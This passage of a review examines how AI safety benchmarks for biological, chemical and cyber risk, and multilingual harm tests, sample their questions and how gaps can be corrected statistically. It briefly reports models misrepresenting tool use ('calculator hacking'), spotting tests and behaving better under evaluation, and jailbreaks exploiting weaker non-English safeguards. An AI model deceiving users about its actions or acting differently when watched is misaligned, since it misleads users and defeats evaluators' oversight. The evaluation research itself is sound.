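*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is based on threat models, which describe the steps an attacker must take and where a chatbot might help. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-option questions about those steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The work cost more than $200,000. The paper describes 2,225 questions on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry, for a total of 4,157. Ho and Berg count only 1,273 for biology and 408 for chemistry, so the version in common use is evidently smaller.

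The team sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science, which a model should keep, and the highest is information that would directly help someone build a weapon. WMDP's questions all come from the middle level. They cover subjects that an attacker would learn first, or that are closely related to the dangerous information or a component of it. Li and colleagues call the test a proxy because they expect a model's knowledge at this level to reflect its knowledge at the highest level.

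WMDP leaves out the most hazardous knowledge because a public test containing it could help an attacker. Two additional experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers advised on US export controls. WMDP also leaves out most defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because engineers use the benchmark to decide what a model should forget.

The reviewers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the team used this private set to test the public one. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous written questions. But both sets came from the same project and had the same format, so the test could not show whether either set predicts what someone could do in a laboratory.

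Many of the biology questions also came from open-access papers that the models had probably seen in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that memorised facts may be over-represented as a result. GPT-4 answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly in 2024, compared with 59.7% in chemistry and 51.8% in cybersecurity. Ho and Berg think the questions often resemble a science quiz. By June 2025 they considered the test largely saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum for the test to tell those models apart.

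The questions are also unevenly spread over the stages of an attack. In cybersecurity, 1,455 questions are about finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, which the team emphasized because this is often the hardest part of an attack. Only 21 are about gathering information on a target, so an average score shows almost nothing about that stage.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Ho and Berg take a similar view of biology benchmarks in general. But a low score is reassuring only if the questions cover the knowledge an attacker would need.

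### Tests built from regulations and protocols

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *SoSBench* from official lists of hazards instead of research papers. They collected terms from regulations and standards issued by US agencies, the United Nations and other international bodies, and added synonyms that only a specialist would recognise. A language model then turned these into harmful requests. The finished test has 3,000 requests, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. It measures how often a model's answers break a safety policy, so a model can score well by refusing, however much it knows.

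An official list is a more deliberate sampling frame than an encyclopedia, but it contains only hazards that regulators have already named. Jiang and colleagues narrowed the list further by trying each request on three small models. They generally excluded a term if no model gave a harmful answer to any version of a request about it, assuming that stronger models would either refuse or lack the information to answer. Small models contain the least information about thinly documented subjects, so this filter probably removed some obscure hazards that a larger model could describe.

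LAB-Bench, a 2024 test of practical biology research, bases some of its questions on published laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments. The question writers introduce an error into a protocol and ask the model what went wrong. AI developers often report LAB-Bench results as evidence about biological risk, although its builders did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. Ho and Berg object that invented errors may not resemble the ones people make, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

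*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, has 1,912 tasks, 125 of them about faulty protocols. It mostly replaces multiple-choice questions with ones that models answer in their own words, and it often requires models to find the relevant document. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the kind of task, so some of the near-perfect scores on the old test probably came from its easier format. Experts still introduced the errors into the protocols by hand, but a few of the protocols had never been published.

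*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) comes closer to everyday practice. Its 149 tasks are based on 96 published protocols, which it compares with versions that scientists wrote on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a related test, the tasks come from changes that scientists actually made. Such changes record some of the know-how missing from the original publication. The method still cannot cover techniques that nobody has published or that nobody on the platform has adapted.

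### Questions that are hard to look up

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, depends much less on published text. Virologists wrote its questions about practical laboratory problems and tried to choose ones that an internet search would not answer. Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, and report that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

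The version released in July 2026 has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model must select all the correct ones and no others:

score = questions with exactly the right set of statements ÷ all questions

This marking is so strict that someone who judged each statement at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries, compared with once in four for a WMDP question. It also magnifies differences in accuracy. If every question had five statements and each judgment were independent, a person who judged about 74% of the statements correctly would score 22%, and a model that judged about 88.5% correctly would score 54%. The experts' low scores therefore don't mean they know only a fifth of their subject.

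The AI company Reflection AI tested its model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models on the text questions from this test and three related ones. The table gives the highest of the 13 scores on each test, from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The last column comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers an OpenAI model from June 2026.

| Test | Text questions | Human reference | Best open model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
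|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% | about 54% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | not given |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% | about 60% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% | about 68% |

The human reference for the virology test is the experts' score, while the references for the other three tests are set above what a typical expert achieved. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the July version of the virology test came out, so the two virology scores for models may not be comparable. But SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every individual expert on all four tests, so knowledge that is hard to look up is evidently not always hard for a model to learn or work out.

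Some models look less knowledgeable than they are because they refuse to answer some questions. Reflection AI counted a refusal as a wrong answer on three of the four tests. In another assessment, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some tests. Leaving out refused questions would give a fairer picture of what each model knows, but the models would then be scored on different questions, and the ones they refused may have been the most dangerous.

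Experts who write test questions can ask about things that nobody has written down, but they can draw only on their own experience. The virology test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as WMDP does, and a text-only run skips 62% of the test's questions. Despite these gaps, the scores are strong evidence that current models can give good written advice on laboratory problems. Researchers have to watch beginners work to find out whether that advice helps them.

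### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no teacher. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests, were switched off.

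The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to the models achieved it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in individual tasks in the analysis of all participants. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% in the model group and 55.3% in the internet group. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates for that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.

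Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out a benefit from the models. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

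The team had chosen the AI models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and on LAB-Bench's protocol and DNA-assembly questions, so high written scores did not guarantee a large benefit to beginners. In a written test, an expert has already worked out the right question and put it in technical language, whereas a beginner in the trial had to notice the problem, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then do the work by hand. Some beginners may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded an image, but those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

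Lack of physical skill is only part of the explanation. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text describes poorly. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for it, which are errors of knowledge that a better model could avoid.

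Models have advanced considerably since then. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial. SecureBio's specialists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with research that could also be misused, although it still needed human judgment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that developers cannot infer a beginner's success rate from a written test score, but it is not evidence that the models of late 2026 would help as little.

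A trial can also leave out parts of the problem. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Ho and Berg report that virologists consider access to equipment a serious obstacle. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks.

### Technical knowledge in other languages

Written tests can make a model seem more useful to a beginner than it is, but they can also miss knowledge it has. The Frontier Model Forum argued in July 2026 that testing only in English may understate what a model can do in areas of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risk, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. It says tests for these risks are especially concentrated in English.

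The brief cites no evidence for this argument, only research on weaker safeguards outside English, which is a separate problem. Weaker safeguards may let a model reveal more information in Telugu than in English, even if it has no additional information in Telugu.

The argument has two parts, and the evidence for each is indirect. The first is that publications in other languages contain technical knowledge missing from English ones. Studies of scholarly databases make this plausible, since commercial indexes omit much of what scholars publish in other languages, but they did not examine hazardous subjects. The second is that a model can learn such knowledge and fail to show it when questioned in English. Experiments by Skow and colleagues support this. Teaching a model an invented fact in one language raised the probability of a correct answer far more in that language than in others. Real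 technical knowledge may transfer better, because it usually appears in several languages and in many forms.

To settle the question, testers would need test items that specialists had written from, say, Russian or Chinese technical literature, rather than a translation of WMDP. They would have to give the model each item in both the original language and English. If the model did better in the original language, English-only tests would be missing some of its hazardous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such a test is hard to build because question writers need both native fluency and expertise in weapons or cyberattacks, and export controls can restrict who may see the questions.

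Even if a model can provide more information than a test in English reveals, it may not add much to what an attacker could already do. Someone who reads Russian may be able to find the same manual with a search engine. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends first measuring what people can find in each language without the model. An English speaker who can't read the manual might gain more from the model than a Russian speaker.

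### Fields with few safety tests

Developers concentrate their tests of dangerous knowledge on a few fields. Reflection AI, for example, assesses Beam for four large-scale risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Farming, the building trades, law and the social sciences are not on that list.

Wang's mapping of 14,767 benchmark papers gives the broadest count by field. The table covers January to August of each year, and a paper can appear in more than one row.

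| Field | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2026 | Share of all papers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and coding | 270 | 1,128 | 19.7% |
| Healthcare and biomedicine | 174 | 736 | 12.8% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 191 | 640 | 11.2% |
| Natural sciences | 121 | 535 | 9.3% |
| Engineering | 61 | 509 | 8.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 51 | 388 | 6.8% |
| Law and public policy | 46 | 219 | 3.8% |

These are benchmarks of every kind, and most probably measure usefulness rather than danger. The social sciences have more papers than cybersecurity, but researchers may not have tested that field more thoroughly for harm. Agriculture and chemistry have no rows of their own. Engineering has a row, but the figures don't show whether any of its 509 papers cover the work of electricians or welders.

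A comparison by Jiang and colleagues is much smaller but covers only safety tests. Of the six tests they list, four cover chemistry and biology, and the other two are general. Two of the four also cover medicine and physics, and only their own test, SoSBench, covers pharmacology and psychology. None of the six is specifically about agriculture, law or the engineering trades. They compiled the list to show what SoSBench added, not to cover every safety test. They also describe WMDP as a test of chemistry and biology, although more than half of its questions are about cybersecurity.

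Jiang and colleagues argue that models are less safe in fields that earlier tests covered less. GPT-5 broke the safety policy in 41.8% of its answers on pharmacology, compared with 10.8% on biology and 12.2% on chemistry. Claude Opus 4.1, without its extended reasoning mode, had rates of 28.8%, 14.6% and 12.8% in the same three fields. But both models had their lowest rates in physics, which only two of the six earlier tests cover, so the number of earlier tests can't be the whole explanation. The requests also differ from field to field, and models may be more willing to discuss controlled drugs because many questions about them have a legitimate medical purpose.

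A field can have few tests for good reasons. Few people could cause mass casualties with knowledge of contract law, and a chatbot's legal advice is more likely to do harm by being wrong, which an accuracy test can measure. A test about pesticides may be listed under chemistry instead of agriculture. Other fields may have few tests because nobody has worked out how an attacker might misuse their knowledge. WMDP began with threat models and covers the three subjects for which it had experts who could write them. Specialists in a neglected field would have to write threat models for it before anyone could tell whether the missing tests matter.

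## Ways to correct for the gaps

Experts may need years to write good tests for a neglected field, but developers can tell readers right away which fields and languages a test leaves out. Statistical methods can improve the estimates for groups that a test covers thinly. Groups with no coverage need new questions, which can come from users' conversations, local experts or other AI models.

### Reporting results by language and field

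A useful report first defines the target population, such as all the health questions that adults in Nigeria ask a chatbot. It also names the reference corpus and gives its date, because a copy of Wikipedia from 2023 lacks every article added since. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders state which aspects of a subject they exclude, and that anyone who reuses a dataset report its limitations. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of questioning, and reporting how much the graders disagreed.

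Separate results for each language and each field can still hide a gap. In this invented example, a developer tests a chatbot on medical and legal questions in two languages and counts the wrong answers.

| | Medicine | Law | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 of 500 (2%) | 12 of 300 (4%) | 22 of 800 (2.8%) |
| Hausa | 12 of 200 (6%) | no questions | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Both languages | 22 of 700 (3.1%) | 12 of 300 (4%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |

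Readers who see only the totals for each language, each field and the whole test have no reason to suspect that the test contains no legal questions in Hausa. The 4% for law comes entirely from English questions. The developer should publish the full grid and write "no questions" in the empty cell, because readers could mistake a blank or a zero for a good result.

This takes little extra work, since the developer already has a grade for every question. The main objection is that small cells give unreliable figures. If a model answers all 20 questions in a cell correctly, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 17%, the upper end of a standard 95% interval. Each cell therefore needs an interval as well as a percentage. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

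When tests cover hazardous knowledge, attackers could also use a detailed grid to find languages nobody has checked. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing the methods and aggregate results of such tests but keeping sensitive questions private. Developers could share the full grid only with regulators and outside evaluators.

### Stratified sampling and weights

Testers who have a list of all the questions they want to describe can divide it into groups and draw a random sample from each, a method called stratified sampling. This lets them take extra questions from small groups. For example, from a million questions that users asked a chatbot, testers could draw 500 in each of two languages.

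| Language | Questions from users | Questions in the test | Chance of selection | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,800 | 10 |
| Hausa | 100,000 | 500 | 1 in 200 | 60 |

The chatbot fails on 70 of the 1,000 test questions, or 7%, but this overstates the overall failure rate because half of the test is in Hausa. To correct it, the testers give each question an inverse-probability weight:

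weight = 1 ÷ chance of selection

Each English question then represents 1,800 questions and each Hausa question represents 200. The estimated number of failures is 10 × 1,800 + 60 × 200 = 30,000, or 3% of the million questions.

A simple random sample of 1,000 would also give about 3%, but it would contain only about 100 Hausa questions. The 95% interval for the Hausa failure rate would be 12% plus or minus about 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 points in the stratified test.

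Now suppose users also ask 50,000 questions in Twi, but the testers' list leaves them out. These questions have no chance of being selected, so their weight would be 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The weighted estimate stays at 3% whether the chatbot fails on none of the Twi questions or all of them, but the true overall rate could be anywhere from 2.9% to 7.6%. The testers could raise the weights of the Hausa questions to represent Twi as well, but that would assume the chatbot fails equally often in both languages.

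To calculate weights, testers also need to know how each item was selected. Kawano and colleagues point out that conversations often reach human graders because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. Nobody can calculate the chance that a given conversation would end up in such a collection.

### Predictions and smoothing

Even a well-designed sample can be too small to say much about each group, and grading more items is expensive. Prediction-powered estimation combines cheap grades for every item with reliable grades for a random few. Suppose an automated judge flags 5% of 10,000 conversations as harmful. People check 200 random conversations and find that 7% are harmful, although the judge flagged only 4% of those 200. The judge's figure was 3 points too low in the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 5% + 3% = 8%. In general,

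estimate = average automated grade for all items + average of (human grade − automated grade) for the checked items

If some items were more likely to be checked than others, the second average needs inverse-probability weights.

Smoothing also uses information from other groups. The average for a group with few graded items is unreliable, so the method moves it towards the value that a statistical model of all the groups predicts:

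smoothed estimate = γ × group's own estimate + (1 − γ) × predicted value

γ = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate, and σ² measures how much the groups' true values vary around their predictions. When a group has few graded items, γ is close to 0 and most of the estimate comes from the model. As the number of graded items grows, d shrinks and γ approaches 1, which shifts the weight to the group's own data.

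Kawano and colleagues tested both methods on data in which they knew every outcome. In one test, they estimated how accurately Microsoft's phi-4 model did on 34 types of task, using a random tenth of 9,324 questions, or about 27 per task type. They repeated the sampling 100 times. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points. The weak predictor is whether an earlier mathematics model answered the question correctly, and the strong one is the share of earlier models that answered it correctly.

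| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Graded sample alone | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Sample and predictions | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Sample and predictions, with the predictor's influence adjusted | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| The same, with smoothing | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| The same, with smoothing that treats related tasks as more alike | 7.2 | 5.9 |

A weak predictor made the estimates worse until the team adjusted its influence. Smoothing the groups towards a common average without a predictor barely helped. The 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, so the estimates had smaller errors without overstating their certainty.

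The second test used the PRISM ratings, which run from 1 to 100. In one sample, smoothing cut the average interval width from 15 points to 7 for the quarter of groups with the least data. Those groups also had the lowest satisfaction, so the method helped most with the groups a developer might most want to examine.

Smoothing works only if the other groups are a good guide to the one in question. Suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of the few graded questions in Twi, the model predicts 5% from better-covered languages, and γ is 0.2. The smoothed estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. This is the better estimate if the 20% was bad luck, but if the chatbot really does fail more often in Twi, smoothing has hidden most of the problem.

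Every group in both of these tests had some graded items. For a group with none, the whole estimate comes from the model, and Kawano and colleagues leave open when such an estimate is reliable. The predictor can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Their mathematics model predicted results well on mathematics tasks but poorly on instruction-following tasks, and an automated judge that is more accurate in English than in Telugu would cause a similar problem. A developer should therefore label a smoothed result for an untested language as a prediction, and grade at least a small random sample in that language before relying on it.

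### Drawing questions from real use

Conversations with chatbots can supply subjects that an encyclopedia lacks, as they did for *WildHallucinations*. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic maps the subjects of its users' conversations without having staff read them. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. A program groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Testers could use these groups as a sampling frame and write more questions about the subjects people raise most often.

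To test Clio, the team had a model write 19,476 conversations with a known mix of topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. The team estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

Clio found thousands of different tasks in a million conversations with Claude. People who wrote in Japanese or Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for the elderly, so a frame based only on English conversations would underrepresent that subject. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) describes users' interests as remarkably similar across languages, with writing tasks making up 30% to 45% of requests. But it compared English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, all of which have a lot of digital text, so its result only weakly supports assuming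 that Hausa speakers ask for the same things.

OpenAI uses conversations directly as test items. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of earlier ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the model's release, the team measured the same misbehaviour in real traffic and compared the results with its forecasts.

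The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Some categories also had a conventional test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before. In those categories, the method was right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%.

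For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of exact rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, some of which engineers can fix.

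The comparison also used the same grader before and after release. If that grader misses harmful replies in Telugu, the forecast and the later measurement will both be too low but may still agree perfectly.

Real conversations also look less like tests than questions built from reference texts do. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it classed at least 98.9% of the conversations in every conventional test as tests, often because of exam-style questions and similar cues. It classed only 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

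### Privacy, missing users and rare harms

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and relationships, so privacy is the most obvious objection to sampling from real conversations. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and it treats facts about a village of 100 people as private. These rules protect users but also remove the kind of obscure subject that encyclopedias already cover poorly. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), so future data will probably omit more of these subjects.

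Researchers disagree about how well these protections work. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical histories from up to 65% of the invented medical chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical. It had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the data it planned to publish, and they identified nobody. The audit is good evidence about the published data, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it does not rule out their attack.

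Outside testers also need a way to use the data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through this system, now called Anthropic Insights. They chose the questions but saw only grouped results. The company found the process slow and demanding, partly because a badly worded question could cause conversations to be misclassified without anyone noticing.

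Public collections avoid this dependence on developers, but they are less representative. Anthropic describes WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use. In the OpenAI study, forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, so the collection is useful to testers who have no better data.

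No collection of chatbot conversations includes people who don't use chatbots. AI systems in languages with little digital text can be slower, less reliable and up to five times as expensive to use as in English, according to *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article from the UN Development Programme and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Speakers of those languages may try a chatbot once and give up, which would make it look as if they have few questions. The OpenAI study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and people who had not agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Someone with an embarrassing medical question might well choose a temporary chat.

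Missing users matter a great deal before a chatbot launches in a new country, but less if testers only want to know how often it harms its present users. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 initial signatories, including leading AI companies, that want to help those people use AI in their own languages. If they succeed, conversations from 2026 will be a poor guide to how people use chatbots in 2031.

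Even a sample that represents all users can miss rare harms. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. But old conversations cannot show what happens when a new model gains an ability that nobody could use before, so developers still need tests for specific dangers, such as hazardous biology.

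### Tests by local authors and experts

People who live in a country can write questions about harms that don't appear in encyclopedias or company records, as participants did in the red-teaming challenge in Singapore. Having native speakers write every question is expensive, so several projects start from existing material.

EPFL's *Beyond translation* (2025) describes INCLUDE, a test in 44 languages that uses questions from local school, university and professional licensing exams. Licensing exams for a country's lawyers or drivers cover its rules. The exams are still a reference corpus with gaps, because exam boards rarely ask about fraud, folk remedies or anything else outside a syllabus.

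Karmim, Pino and colleagues built the LatamQA dataset because existing tests contained little about Latin America (*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, 2026). It combines Wikipedia, Wikidata and the judgment of social scientists. The team started from Wikipedia categories such as "Culture of Chile" and collected the articles in them and their subcategories. A sociologist removed irrelevant categories, such as lists of people who attended a particular school, leaving 154,000 articles. The team then labelled 500 articles by hand for cultural relevance and trained a program to sort the rest.

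A language model then wrote the questions and the wrong answers. A sociologist helped choose the model's instructions by comparing questions written under different definitions of culture. The team checked 100 answers and found that the articles supported all of them. The finished set has 23,499 multiple-choice questions on 20 countries, in Spanish or Portuguese with English translations.

When asked in Spanish, all nine models with published scores did better on questions about Spain than on similar questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. GPT-4.1-mini scored 88.0% on Spain and 81.5% on Latin America. Because the language was the same, it can't explain the gap by itself, though the questions about Spain may have been easier. All nine models did better in Spanish than in English on the questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. On the questions about Brazil, three did slightly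 better in English than in Portuguese, although Karmim and colleagues say that all the models did better in the region's own languages.

In LatamQA, the sociologist could remove irrelevant material but could not add a dish, festival or local institution that had no Wikipedia article. LatamQA therefore selects better material from Wikipedia but doesn't fill its gaps. Experts could fill some of them by listing important subjects before looking at Wikipedia, then writing questions about the missing ones themselves.

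A test in a local language can depend on Wikipedia just as much as an English one. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reviewed Icelandic benchmarks and found that all three question-answering tests in its review came from Wikipedia. The paper criticises one of them because nobody had checked its questions by hand, although a similar test with checked questions already existed.

MLCommons, an industry group that publishes the AILuminate safety benchmark, gives local partners more control. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (MLCommons, 2026) reports that partners in four places had written and checked more than 7,000 prompts that combine text with an image. The partners also decide what a good answer is. In one prompt from Singapore, a user asks about giving a clock to a Chinese colleague who is retiring. A good answer warns that the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like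 one about attending a funeral.

Most of these prompts apparently began in English, and the partners then translated them into languages such as Hindi and Tamil. Like AfriGuard, they may miss harms that depend on local wording, although MLCommons also plans to include prompts originally written in regional dialects. The test also needs several reviewers from each place, because people from the same culture may disagree about what a good answer is.

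AILuminate has added languages more slowly than MLCommons hoped. In a February 2025 press release on Business Wire, MLCommons said the benchmark was available in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi to follow later that year. Its *Expanding AILuminate* lists English, French and "limited Chinese" text benchmarks, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese still in research. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also described Hindi as planned.

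### Choosing which languages to cover

People speak more than 7,000 languages, too many to commission expert-written tests in all of them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of coverage for tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks.

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First | High-priority languages | Full testing |
| Second | Additional languages | Basic testing |
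| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety standard and targeted research |

Developers would choose the first group by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources. The last criterion could repeat the existing imbalance, because languages that already have good texts and trained experts are the cheapest to test. Attackers can pick whichever language has the weakest protection, so the Forum recommends testing more languages for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, than for other risks.

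The brief does not assign languages to tiers or say how many questions each tier needs. A minimum standard is also hard to define for a model that barely understands the language. Song and colleagues say that most low-resource languages still cannot be tested systematically for safety, because the model must first understand the prompts. They recommend testing first whether the model can read the script and follow instructions, and testing safety later.

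Community projects could provide the texts and trained people that these tests need. In the UN Development Programme's Local Language Accelerators, which include projects in Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, local groups decide who owns the data and who shares in the revenue. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* commits its supporters to setting benchmarks and making sure developers use them. Local control may slow a project down, but speakers have little reason to donate texts and time if only a distant company benefits. These plans for building tests do not yet show that the tests will find harms that other tests miss.

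### Using AI models to write tests

A language model can generate thousands of topics in minutes, including many without a Wikipedia article, as LLMpedia did. But the model was trained on text with the same imbalances, so it is less likely to generate subjects that rarely appear in that text, and more likely to produce wrong answer keys for them.

Published evidence on model-written tests is mostly about their quality. *CHIMERA* (2026) used two AI judges to rank mathematics and physics problems without being told who wrote them. On average, the judges ranked problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above those from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by human experts. The judges were earlier models from the same two companies, so they may favor the kinds of problems these models write. The researchers also matched the topics of Gemini's problems to those of GPT-5's, so the comparison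 cannot show which topics Gemini would have chosen.

*Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments* (2025) comes closer to measuring diversity. GPT-4o often failed to write the type of question the researchers requested, but its overall mix of types closely matched that of a collection written by people. However, a good mix of question types does not ensure that a test covers Africa at all.

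*InfoSynth* (2026) offers a low-compute way to measure how new and varied a set of generated problems is without running models on them. Researchers could use such a measure to detect when a model keeps writing the same question in different words. It cannot reveal a missing subject unless they compare the set with a collection that includes that subject.

None of these three studies shows whether model-written tests cover what encyclopedias omit. To find out, researchers could ask a model to list every subject that matters to a particular group, such as farmers in northern Ghana, and compare its list with one the farmers wrote separately. Until someone does this, models are more useful for suggesting subjects, as they did for XL-SafetyBench, than for confirming that a list is complete.

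### Checks against a known truth

Researchers have checked only some of these corrections against results they already knew or could measure later. None of those checks included a group that was completely missing.

| Correction | Known result | Who or what the check left out |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Kawano and colleagues) | Every grade in two datasets | Groups with no graded items |
| Mapping topics of use (Tamkin and colleagues) | Invented conversations with known topics | Topics outside the team's list |
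| Replaying conversations (Williams and colleagues) | Rates after release | People who did not use the service |
| Three language tiers | None | No check yet |
| Local and expert authors | None | No check yet |
| Model-written topic lists | None | No check yet |

The best-tested methods improve estimates for people and subjects already in the data. Questions written by local authors have a better chance of covering those that are missing, but nobody has measured how much closer these questions bring a score to the true rate of harm.

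Researchers could measure this by creating a gap on purpose. They would take a well-documented field, hide the articles that a small Wikipedia edition would probably lack, and build a test from the rest. Local experts who had not seen the hidden articles would then add questions, and the researchers would check whether the model's new score was closer to its score on a test of the full field. The model would have to be trained without the hidden articles and other texts about the same subjects. Otherwise it would answer questions about those subjects better than questions about undocumented ones, and the gap would look less harmful than it is.
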